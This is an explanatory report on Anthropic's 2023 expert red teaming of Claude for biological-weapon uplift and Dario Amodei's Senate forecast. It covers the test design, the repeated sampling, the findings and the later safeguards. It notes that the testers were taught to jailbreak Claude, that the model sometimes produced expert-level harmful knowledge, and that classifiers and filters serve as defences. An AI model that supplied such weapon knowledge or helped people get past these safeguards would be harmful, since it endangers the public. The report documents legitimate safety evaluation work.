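# Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity red teaming of Claude and its forecast to the US Senate

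## What happened in 2023, and what do the terms mean?

In the first half of 2023, the AI company Anthropic had biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours testing what its language model, Claude, could tell someone who wanted to build a biological weapon. Biosecurity is the field that works to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word using a vast body of text, then trained further to answer questions. Claude could supply some of the specialist knowledge that a person trying to build such a weapon would lack, though incompletely and unreliably. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "the first, nascent signs of risk" in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023). On July 25, 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems might be able to supply all of that knowledge within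 two to three years if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. Counted from the hearing, the forecast window ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

### Dates and parties

According to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific had worked with AI developers since February 2023, and Anthropic was the first to approach it. On July 11, Anthropic released Claude 2 to the public in the United States and Britain. Its announcement, *Claude 2* (Anthropic, 2023), reported that the model did twice as well as its predecessor on an in-house test of harmful prompts. The announcement did not mention biological weapons.

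Ten days later, on July 21, President Biden's administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) named biosecurity among the risks the testing should guard against. But where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than those already released, and the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* lists Claude 2 among those released models.

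Amodei testified on Tuesday, July 25, before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also testified. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by praising the White House commitments and then called them "unspecific and unenforceable" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, official record, 2024). On July 26, the day after the senators heard the forecast, Anthropic published its own account of how it had done the tests, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), but withheld the detailed findings as too sensitive. The account refers only to "our model", so it is unclear how much of the testing involved Claude 2 and how much an earlier version.

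Anthropic is a San Francisco-based public benefit corporation, meaning its charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. Amodei co-founded it after working at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Senator Josh Hawley asked him about press reports that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Anthropic was thus selling the kind of product it warned about, an objection Amodei raised himself in his written testimony. He answered that the benefits would be large if the risks could be contained, that the United States would cede the technology to adversaries if it held back, and that a company building the most advanced models could develop safety techniques and anticipate dangers.

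Gryphon's business was assessing biological risk. Deloitte, the consulting firm that bought nearly all of Gryphon's assets in April 2024, dates Gryphon's work to 2005. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health commissioned Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, according to the Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, had been a United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq before the war there and had led the UN's biological analysis laboratories, according to *Rocco Casagrande*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic's post mentioned "top biosecurity experts" but didn't name the firm. The connection became public in November 2023, when Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*,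 reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon for the 150 hours. Gryphon was therefore a paid contractor, which is relevant when weighing its judgments, but its staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and were better placed than Anthropic's engineers to distinguish a dangerous answer from a merely alarming one.

### The terms

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do harm, so that its makers can measure and fix its weaknesses. Suppose a school buys a chatbot that should help children with arithmetic without giving them the answers. Before term starts, a few teachers could red team it by spending an afternoon posing as lazy pupils and writing down every trick that works. Most of the testing that AI companies did before 2023 was not much more elaborate than this. In 2023, Anthropic used the term "frontier threats red teaming" for a long, expert-led version focused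 on dangers to national security. It estimated that this required more than 100 hours of close work with a model, shared between experts in the subject and experts in language models.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools, such as the internet. For a harmless example, suppose twenty people who have never baked get a day to make a sourdough loaf. Ten can use only the internet, and the other ten can also use a chatbot. A baker then scores the loaves without knowing who made which. If the chatbot group's loaves are no better, the chatbot gave no uplift, even if it answered questions about fermentation well. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have an AI model with similar people who do not.

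Anthropic's post of July 2023 does not use the word "uplift", but it does compare what someone could do with a model to what they could do with only the internet. Anthropic wrote that a model might speed up work a person could already do, or might let them do things they could not do at all. Giving someone an ability they lacked is a much larger change than saving time for someone who already had it. A year later the term was standard. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on that model, describes a test of uplift that OpenAI designed with Gryphon. The test randomly assigned experts and novices to answer written questions with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained not to refuse.

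Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Amodei called them "guardrails and mitigations" in his testimony. The developer of the arithmetic chatbot might train it to give hints and use a second program to check each reply for finished answers before the child sees it. A member of staff might read suspicious conversations, and the school might close the account of a pupil who keeps trying to get answers. An unmitigated model is a model used without such safeguards, like OpenAI's research version. Gryphon's experts used a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on Anthropic's public product, so their results don't by themselves show what a member of the public could get from Claude.

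Several of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how people use the model, change it or withdraw it. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so its maker can do none of these things. Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee that someone could retune a public model to a new task very cheaply, without spending the hundred million dollars or so it costs to train one, and he advised against releasing more large models this way. Anthropic also expected that people could adapt open models for harmful biology once capable enough ones were available.

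### Why it takes several kinds of expertise

No single training equips a person to make a biological weapon, because the stages of the work draw on different sciences and on some skills that no science course covers. Casagrande observed that even an experienced scientist would have no formal training in some of what is needed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programs, told Matsakis that each stage requires different, highly trained experts, including specialists in the particular type of organism.

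Amodei's argument to the senators also started from the fact that certain steps require specialized knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. He said this scarcity helps keep people safe. He used "missing pieces" to mean the hard-to-find knowledge that a would-be attacker lacks. If one program could stand in for several absent specialists, this knowledge would no longer be scarce.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. How well a program can replace an absent specialist depends partly on how much of this skill the work requires. For example, a bread recipe says to knead until the dough is smooth and elastic. A baker can recognize that point by touch, but a beginner who has memorized the recipe will often stop too soon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that tacit knowledge matters especially in biology, because the raw material is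 fragile, and that an AI model cannot replicate what a person learns at the bench. Her argument applies mainly to the wet lab, where people handle real biological material, rather than to planning on paper.

The line between tacit and written knowledge is less firm than this suggests. Experienced people write some of their craft down in troubleshooting guides and answers to one another's questions, and a language model can learn from that. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o on written questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 69 percent, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*. A written test can measure only the part of a skill that someone has put into words. One of the main disagreements between Amodei and his critics was over how large the rest is and how much it holds a beginner back.

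### What came before

In 2022, Anthropic had ordinary people red-team its models on a large scale. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 Americans, most of them through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. About 50 of these workers made most of the 38,961 attempts. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech and violence.

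The method worked tolerably for insults, which anyone can judge, although even there reviewers often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded. It failed on technical subjects because when a worker asked for instructions to make something dangerous and the model answered confidently, the people involved might not know enough to tell whether the answer was right. Ganguli and colleagues admitted this and suggested asking outside organizations with the relevant expertise to do the testing. Amodei co-wrote the paper, and the contract with Gryphon followed that suggestion closely.

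In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4. It published the results in March 2023, in a safety report appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The more than 50 experts came from fields including education, law, nuclear risk and biological risk. Those who tested the model on unconventional weapons compared it with search engines and found that it shortened research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. They also found that many answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and that longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI had therefore published work using both specialists and a comparison with search engines four months before Anthropic's post. Anthropic's project spent more hours on a single subject.

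Congress had heard a related warning from Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. On February 28, in *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) presented synthetic biology and AI as separate threats, linking synthetic biology to new viruses and AI to cyber weapons and disinformation. On March 8, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) connected the two, telling a Senate committee that AI could serve "the design of advanced biological weapons" and asking for more spending on biosecurity.

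Amodei cited Matheny's March testimony as raising "some similar concerns", but their main concerns differed. Matheny feared pathogens more destructive than any in nature, a danger that grows as the most skilled people become more capable. Amodei worried mainly about how many people could do harm at all.

### Knowledge, help and attack

Much of the argument since 2023 has conflated three questions: what a model can answer correctly, whether its answers help a person more than other sources would, and whether an attack follows. A chatbot might pass a written exam in baking without helping a beginner bake a better loaf than a cookbook would. Even if it did help, the beginner might not go on to open a bakery.

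Red teaming mostly tests what accurate and detailed information a model can produce. Casagrande wrote in December 2023 that his team's study did not by itself determine whether that information was "enabling", or whether a model supplied it better than a search engine or even a library. Finding out whether the information helps requires an uplift trial, and he called the lack of any large enough trial a major shortcoming of the work so far.

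An attack depends on more than information. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes information as one "ingredient" among several, because an attacker would also need equipment and materials that export controls and licensing rules make hard to get. It also says that OpenAI's testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for an attack. Someone must also want to carry out the attack, and no test of a model can measure that.

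Amodei said that AI systems might come to hold all the missing pieces, and that many more people might then have the technical ability to carry out a large attack. He did not predict that anyone would carry one out, so three years without such an attack would not refute his forecast. A model's high score on a biology exam would not be enough to confirm it either, because the forecast concerned the help a model could give people as well as its knowledge.

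## How did the experts test Claude, and what did they find?

Most public information about the 150 hours comes from two short accounts, Anthropic's post of July 2023 and the written statement Casagrande gave to a forum on AI risk, which he attended at Senator Chuck Schumer's invitation on December 6, 2023. Anthropic explained how it had organized the work and what it concluded. Casagrande described the test, including roughly how many questions his team wrote and how many times they put each one to a model. Neither published a score, but the few numbers they gave are enough to work out a good deal about what the findings can mean.

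Anthropic treated biology as a test project. It wanted a first measurement of the risk and a procedure it could repeat for other dangers to national security.

### Deciding what information is dangerous

The work began with threat models, which are descriptions of how someone might cause harm and what they would need to do it. Anthropic and the experts had to settle what kind of information is dangerous, how a person would combine it, and how accurate a model's answers would have to be, and how often, to pose a danger. In the 2022 crowdworker project, a single bad reply could count as a success. Anthropic rejected that standard here because causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information.

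Suppose a job takes five steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It will get all five right about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, that rises to about 33 percent (0.8^5). A model can therefore look impressive on single questions and still be a poor guide to the whole job, and a moderate improvement on each step can make it about ten times as likely to get the whole job right. This calculation is rough, since a person can notice a mistake and try again, but it explains why the experts cared how often the model was right and not only whether it could ever produce a right answer.

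In October 2023 Anthropic gave more detail in a case study for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), the experts also identified the barriers that now stop people from doing harm, and chose those whose removal would meaningfully raise the risk. They then designed diagnostic tasks, which a model could do only if it had the ability in question. For example, someone testing whether a chatbot could stand in for a violin maker would ask about the step that most apprentices get wrong, rather than what a violin is.

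Amodei told the senators that the key in biology was to have world experts and to "zero in on a few things," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Focusing this way was sensible because a model that explains the easy steps adds nothing to what a textbook offers. The results therefore measure how Claude did on selected hard and dangerous questions, and are weak evidence of its knowledge of biology in general.

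The question of how good an answer has to be before it is dangerous seems to have stayed open for longer. In late October, Gryphon's chief scientific officer, Margaret Rush, told IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, that the firm was developing "Red Lines", levels of capability at which a model's risk of enabling misuse probably outweighs its benefits to science and society (Rush, 2023, *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk*). This was three months after Anthropic had published its conclusions.

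### The questions and the interface

Gryphon's staff wrote a rubric of several dozen questions. Casagrande said they tested for critical gaps in knowledge along the entire technical pathway, from the first decisions to the attack itself. This range followed from the threat models, since an AI model that could answer questions about only some stages could not take anyone through the whole process.

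Other developers had found ways to test models with much less human labor. Google DeepMind, for instance, had one language model write questions for its chatbot Gopher and used another program to score the replies. The Frontier Model Forum says the model wrote about 500,000 questions. But automatic scoring has the same problem with technical subjects that the crowdworkers had.

The experts had enough time to read the answers carefully. If "several dozen" means about 40 questions, and the team asked each one ten times, they had 400 answers to judge. Over 150 hours, that allows more than 20 minutes per answer. The true figure must be lower because the experts also spent some of the time in open conversation with the model, but they could still have checked a doubtful answer against the literature.

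The experts used a special interface without the public product's monitoring, but Anthropic's staff still had to teach them to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The need for these lessons implies that the model still had at least some of its training to refuse, so the experts were not using a completely unmitigated model.

This affects how to read the results, because a tester can mistake a refusal for ignorance. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with a test of social bias. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), a post by Anthropic, reports that some of its models scored zero for bias because they were not answering the questions, which the staff discovered only after a colleague asked about it. The same post describes an audit by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. After reading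 the final report, Anthropic's staff realized that they could have helped the auditors find more, because AI companies have most of the skill in getting a model to perform near its limits. Teaching Gryphon's experts to use Claude well was a remedy for this problem, but nobody can be sure that it was a complete one, and Claude may have had abilities that the experts did not find.

Gryphon's staff knew which questions mattered and could tell good answers from bad ones, and a beginner can't do either. The 150 hours of testing therefore showed what specialists could get out of Claude, which is probably more than the would-be attackers Amodei was worried about would have got.

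### Why they asked each question at least ten times

A language model picks each word partly at random from those it rates as likely, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Casagrande said this was why his team asked every question in the rubric at least ten times.

If a model answers a question correctly 10 percent of the time, a tester who asks once will usually get a wrong answer and may conclude that the model cannot answer it. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. In general, if the model is right with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

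Ten attempts are good for finding out whether a model can ever answer a question, but much worse for finding out how often it does. The usual measure of this imprecision is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate. For a true rate p and n attempts, it equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is largest when the model is right half the time.

| True rate of correct answers | Chance of at least one correct answer in 10 attempts | Standard error with 10 attempts | Standard error with 10,000 attempts |
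|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 3 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 65% | 9 points | 0.3 points |
| 25% | 94% | 14 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 16 points | 0.5 points |

With ten attempts, a model that is right half the time could easily score 3 or 7 out of 10. Ten wrong answers also do not prove that a model is unable to answer correctly, because a model that is right a quarter of the time would get all ten wrong about once in 18 tests.

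Asking the same question many times reduces only the uncertainty caused by randomness in the answers. The wording of the question can matter just as much. Anthropic found that trivial changes to the format of a popular multiple-choice exam, such as labeling the options (1) instead of (A), could shift a model's accuracy by about 5 percent. A tester who asks one wording 10,000 times will know the rate for that wording almost exactly, but may still be several points off for the same question worded differently.

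### The comparison with older versions

Ten attempts per question would have been too few to compare two versions of a model. If a new version is right 60 percent of the time and an older one 30 percent, the standard error of the gap between them is about 21 points with ten attempts each, so chance could easily hide the real 30-point difference and occasionally reverse it. With 10,000 attempts each, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points.

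This is presumably why the second test was so much bigger. Casagrande said that it involved more than a dozen questions "asked 10,000 times." He said his team ran it with the developers, using versions that simulated how models performed several months or a year before the study. The earlier versions were "significantly less able" to answer. The team probably asked each question 10,000 times. If 10,000 was the total across all questions, each got fewer than 800 attempts, and the standard error for one question rises to almost 2 percentage points, which is still very low.

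A program almost certainly did most of the marking. Thirteen questions at 10,000 attempts each make 130,000 answers for a single version of a model, and a person reading one answer a minute would need more than 2,000 hours to get through them. Casagrande did not say how the program worked or how often it agreed with his experts. Random errors tend to average out in a large test, but a program that misjudges a certain kind of answer will misjudge it every time. If newer models merely wrote in a more confident and complete style, and the program gave that style higher marks, some of the measured progress would not be real.

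"Significantly" is also ambiguous here. In statistics, a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and with 10,000 attempts even a drop from 30 percent to 28 percent would qualify. Casagrande seems to have meant a larger difference. He added that if his team had done the study a year earlier, they would probably have judged the risk to be low, because the models of that time did not understand scientific concepts. A two-point drop would not justify that remark. But he gave no figure for the gap, so nobody outside the project can tell how fast the models were improving, and a forecast depends on that rate.

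He also did not explain how the developers simulated an older model. They might have used a smaller model, or one saved partway through its training. Anthropic reported indications that models become more capable as they get larger. If smaller models stood in for older ones in the 10,000-attempt test, Anthropic and Casagrande may have been describing the same result. Otherwise, they had two separate reasons to expect progress.

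Later evidence from other sources supports the direction of the finding. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* traces scores on several published biology tests over time. In early 2023 most models scored below human experts, but AI systems have since passed the experts and come close to perfect scores on most of the tests. These tests cover general biology and laboratory knowledge, so they cannot confirm what Gryphon found about weapons, but they make it unlikely that the improvement Casagrande saw was an accident of his questions or marking.

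Anthropic has since explained the trend by saying that models learn biology from the scientific papers, books and online discussions in their training data, and that this knowledge has grown to a surprising degree as the models have improved. Claude could therefore learn about pathogens without anyone at Anthropic setting out to teach it.

### What the experts found

Anthropic reported that Claude could sometimes produce accurate, detailed and useful knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas the experts studied but frequent in some. Anthropic did not name the areas. Casagrande sounded more alarmed. He wrote that the most advanced models could supply useful and accurate information at every step of the pathway. He said they often made mistakes or invented things, but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly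 always.

These two accounts can both be right. Suppose that the rubric had 40 questions of equal difficulty, and that the model got 38 of them right at least once in ten attempts. That is the expected result for a model that is right about a quarter of the time on any one attempt. Such a model would answer almost all the questions correctly at least sometimes, but not very often. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a quarter is only a rough guide. Still, a typical rate of a few percent would be too low to fit what Casagrande reported, and 90 percent would be too high to fit what Anthropic reported.

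A model that is right a quarter of the time is more useful to an experienced scientist, who can often pick out the two or three good answers in ten, than to a beginner, who sees ten confident answers that contradict one another. Casagrande said that experienced scientists could learn about parts of the work that scientific training doesn't cover, and that people with less training could get help with choosing and handling material and solving problems in the laboratory. He did not say how reliable the answers were for each group, although beginners most need them to be reliable.

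One member of Gryphon's team had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studies a virus capable of causing a pandemic. This person found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. Of all the findings, this one bears most directly on tacit knowledge, and it is some evidence that the models can draw on more than textbooks. But it is one person's judgment about one virus, and common problems are the ones that people are most likely to have written down. It doesn't show whether the models could help with an uncommon problem, or with one that a beginner cannot describe.

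Anthropic concluded that an unmitigated model could both save an attacker time and add to what the attacker was able to do. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast." The experts had measured the model's knowledge, and Anthropic estimated how much difference that knowledge would make. Nobody had yet run an uplift trial, and Anthropic listed a comparison with search engines among the experiments it still wanted to do.

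Anthropic was also more confident about some of its reasons than others. It had found indications that increasing the size of models makes them more capable, but it only thought that access to tools, such as other software, would improve their abilities in biology.

By October the conclusion had shifted a little. In its case study for the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic attributed the danger of speeding up an attacker's work to "future generations" of models. It no longer mentioned tasks that a person could not do at all without a model, and it dropped the phrase about small effects. Anthropic did not explain the changes, which may just be edits for length. But the October version says only that future models might help an attacker, and leaves out the July conclusion that the model of the day probably already did, though not by much.

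Casagrande wrote that the models' grasp of critical information had left him "surprised and dismayed." A few weeks earlier, he had told Matsakis that they were far more capable in science than he had expected. Because he is a former weapons inspector, his surprise is some evidence of the models' ability, but how much depends on how low his expectations had been.

### Whose results were they?

It isn't always clear that the results are about Claude. Casagrande began by saying that Anthropic had asked his firm to red-team "the models," and then wrote mostly about frontier models in general. He said the comparison with older versions was a collaboration with "the developers," in the plural. By October 2023, according to Rush, Gryphon was working with three leading developers, the US government and the government of another G7 country. Some of what Casagrande told the Senate forum in December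 may therefore come from other companies' models, or from work he did after the 150 hours.

There is a little evidence about which version of Claude the experts tested. At the July hearing, Senator Blumenthal recalled from the written testimony and a conversation with Amodei that the experts had worked for months to identify and reduce the risks Claude 2 might raise. Amodei did not correct him. But Anthropic released Claude 2 only near the end of the six months, so the experts must have spent much of their time on earlier or unfinished versions.

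As a paid contractor, Gryphon had a reason to please its client and also a reason to find a danger serious enough to need more work from Gryphon. It did get more work, from Anthropic and from others. None of this shows that Casagrande slanted his conclusions, and he had a long career in biosecurity to protect. Anthropic disclosed in *Red teaming and model evaluations*, its answers to questions from the British government, that it had "contracted with a third party" to look for misuses relevant to national security. It had also argued in its July post that new, impartial organizations should run such tests in future, which suggests that it did not consider its own arrangement good enough for the long run.

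### The safeguards that followed

Anthropic changed Claude's training so that the model could better tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. Most people who ask about viruses are students, doctors or researchers, so refusing them all would be safe but would make the model useless. Anthropic used constitutional AI, in which a company writes a list of principles and has a model check answers against it. Amodei told the senators that this training runs in a loop. One copy of the system can help train another, which reduces the need for people to read disturbing material.

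Anthropic also added filters built on classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. The filters were meant to make it harder for an attacker to collect the many connected, expert-level pieces of information needed to cause harm. Such a filter can help even if it misses many dangerous replies. If someone needs ten pieces of information and the filter blocks half of all dangerous replies at random, the chance of getting all ten at the first attempt is about one in a thousand. The real protection is weaker, because real filters do not err at random and people can try more than once. Anthropic also designed the stronger classifiers it introduced in 2025 to detect long chains of specific questions, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

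Other systems looked for and disrupted users who were trying to break Anthropic's rules. Amodei told the Senate that the company had introduced its mitigations "to ensure" that nobody misused the public version of Claude in this way. Anthropic was more careful in its post a day later, saying that the changes to training "meaningfully reduce" harmful answers and that the filters make an attacker's task harder. The post gave no figures for either effect. It also did not report that the biosecurity experts had gone back and attacked the public version with all its safeguards on, which would have been the most direct way to find out whether the safeguards worked.

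Finally, Anthropic began a pilot program to tell other developers about dangers it had discovered and ways to reduce them. Amodei told the senators that the aim was less to inform the public than to make other companies aware. The case for such a program is strong, because an attacker can try another chatbot if one refuses. Anthropic did not say which companies took part or what it told them.

After the red teaming, Gryphon held a series of workshops for Anthropic with more than 20 biosecurity experts to find out what else a model should not help with. The experts discussed dangerous scenarios and the gaps in knowledge that now prevent them. They considered damage to ecosystems and to industries that depend on biology, as well as weapons. Casagrande said that the results would help train Anthropic's models, and that he wanted to keep developers from taking too narrow a view of safety. The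 workshops essentially repeated the first stage of the project with more people and a wider range of harms, which suggests that the original threat models, which focused on a few things, had left a good deal out.

### From expert conversations to automatic tests

Experts' time is expensive, and developers release new models every few months, so Anthropic wanted to turn what the experts had learned into tests that a computer could run. It reported in July 2023 that it had developed some quantitative evaluations, but admitted a few months later that red teaming was still "more art than science." Two teams could examine the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

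Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) gave a fuller account a year later. Experts first describe a threat and probe the model informally, then standardize their questions more as they come to understand the problem. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on those questions, and the developer can put them all to each new model in a fraction of the time. The variations also keep the test from depending on a single wording, which repeating the same question does not do. But somebody still has to decide whether the answers are right, and a mistake in the experts' original questions will spread to every variation.

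Anthropic also said in 2024 that outside experts sometimes tested the public versions of Claude and sometimes tested non-commercial versions with different safeguards. Testing a version with fewer safeguards, as the experts did in 2023, shows what could go wrong if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

The project also gained a permanent staff. Anthropic told the British government in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* that a former UK official was leading the work and setting up a new team for it. Anthropic's 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4 had separate entries for expert red teaming, questions about bioweapons knowledge and an uplift trial. In 2023 the first two had been parts of a single project, and the third had been on a to-do list.

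### What Anthropic and Gryphon did not publish

Neither Anthropic nor Gryphon has published the questions, which would show attackers what critical knowledge they lack. They also withheld details that would have taught an attacker very little, including the number of experts who took part in the 150 hours, Claude's scores and error rate, how many areas counted as "most," how much worse the older versions did, and how often two experts disagreed about the same answer. When Matsakis asked about the findings in November 2023, Anthropic declined to say more.

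The missing error rates are the most serious of these gaps. A model that is right 25 percent of the time and one that is right 75 percent of the time would both fit the phrase "at least sometimes," but the second would be far more useful for a job with many steps. Without the rates, other researchers could not repeat the test on a later model and measure the change.

Anthropic could not lift all of the secrecy itself. It found that some tests needed people with security clearances, who might be unable to tell the company what they had discovered. It also feared that testers could get into legal trouble if a model produced legally controlled information, and it asked governments to create a legal safe harbor for this kind of work.

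A small number of people heard more. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that Casagrande briefed White House officials in the spring of 2023, so the government learned of the results while the study was still under way or had only just ended. The report adds that Anthropic had left him free to tell the government what he had found, in a passage that the chemistry blogger Chemjobber reproduced with some scorn in *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024). Amodei testified that Anthropic had briefed a number of officials and private research institutes, who all found the results "disquieting." He offered a more detailed private briefing to any senator who wanted one.

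## What did Dario Amodei tell the Senate, and how did Washington respond?

Amodei gave the senators his forecast in writing, repeated it aloud, leaving out some words, and returned to it several times under questioning. Anthropic published another version the next day. The versions differ on what exactly the danger was, how likely it was, and whether safeguards could prevent it.

### The wordings of the forecast

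Amodei worded his forecast most carefully in his written testimony. He sorted the risks of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term, and defined the medium-term risks as "those we will face in two to three years." His main example was biology. He wrote that extending current progress over that period suggested "a substantial risk" that AI systems could supply all the missing pieces, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place." He added that this "could greatly widen" the range of people with the technical capability for a large-scale attack.

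His spoken statement to the senators was shorter. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he kept the substantial risk and the two-to-three-year timeframe but left out the condition about safeguards. He also combined the two sentences, so that AI systems would fill in the missing pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks." In doing so, he dropped the word "could" and the reference to technical capability. He probably made these cuts to save time, since he called the statement "short remarks" and mentioned Anthropic's own safeguards a few sentences later.

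Later, Senator Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures were within reach. In his answer, Amodei described the biological risks from his testimony as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years." "Likely" normally means more probable than not, while his earlier phrase, "a substantial risk," can mean a much lower probability, such as a one-in-ten chance of a serious complication from surgery. The change of wording is weak evidence that he had a higher probability in mind, because he was restating his testimony in the middle of a long, unscripted sentence.

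Near the end of the hearing, Senator Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Amodei said there was not much time. To focus people's minds on the biological risks, he said, "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." He may have meant the years when the danger would arrive or the years by which Congress needed rules in force, but "some chance of 2024" fits the first reading better. In his next sentence he again made the forecast conditional, predicting "a really bad time" if nothing was in place to restrain what people could do with AI. His dates were also looser than before, since 2025 and 2026 span two years and his earlier forecast had a one-year window.

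Anthropic's post of July 26 is the most tentative version of the forecast. The company worried that the risks "may be actualized" in two to three years, rather than five or more, if unmitigated. These risks were models speeding up an attacker's work and letting the attacker do new things. Anthropic did not predict that models would supply all the missing pieces. "Actualized" is vague. It presumably meant that the two effects would become large enough to matter, since Anthropic had just said that both probably existed already on a small scale, but it could also mean that somebody would use a model to do harm.

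| Version | Probability | Condition | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's written testimony | "a substantial risk" | No appropriate safeguards | AI systems can supply all the missing pieces | 2–3 years |
| His spoken statement | "a substantial risk" | None stated | The same, "enabling many more actors" to carry out attacks | 2–3 years |
| His answer to Blumenthal | "likely" | None stated | "The bio risks" come | 2–3 years |
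| His answer to Hawley | "some chance" for 2024, otherwise unstated | Nothing in place to restrain uses of AI | "A really bad time" | 2025 or 2026, perhaps 2024 |
| Anthropic's post | "may" | "If unmitigated" | Models' help to attackers is "actualized" | 2–3 years |

None of the five includes a number, and no senator asked Amodei for one. One listener could take "a substantial risk" to mean a 15 percent chance and another a 60 percent chance, and they might reasonably want different laws.

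The condition affects how the forecast would be judged afterwards. If by 2026 an unmitigated model could supply everything an attacker lacked, but safeguards stopped the public version from doing so, the written forecast would look right about what models could do, but the spoken one would look wrong because the model would not have enabled many more people to attack.

### Biology at the hearing

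The hearing lasted two and a quarter hours, and the senators spent little of it on biology. They asked mostly about elections, scams, privacy, songwriters, chip factories and the pay of workers in Kenya who had screened disturbing text for ChatGPT. Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, was the only senator in the committee's record who mentioned a biological attack, although Bartz's Reuters story, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, makes both parties sound preoccupied with biological weapons. The alarm about AI in general did cross party lines. Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, feared that a few corporations would control the technology, and complained of "absolutely zero movement" in the Senate on serious laws for big technology companies.

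Blumenthal made the warning sound more urgent than Amodei had. In his opening remarks, he said several witnesses had "put the timeline at 2 years" for the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. He later spoke of superhuman AI that might develop a pandemic virus "on its own," which is a different danger from a person misusing a chatbot. Amodei replied that he expected the biological risks in two to three years and the risks from truly autonomous models after that, though perhaps not long after.

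Neither Bartz nor Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) included the two-to-three-year forecast, so newspaper readers got a vaguer warning than the Senate did. Bartz also reported that Amodei said AI could not yet help build a biological weapon, but he had testified that AI tools could already fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably.

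The most detailed exchange about the red teaming concerned who should do it. Blumenthal recalled Amodei telling him about a company that "basically used graduate students to do the same task" for which Anthropic had hired world-class experts. Blumenthal asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei declined to criticize any company. He agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise but thought it mattered more that the testing process could change as people learned which tests worked. He compared AI to the early years of flying, when people had little idea whether a big machine would crash. He said a developer could run a test with the best intentions and later discover that it was unreliable.

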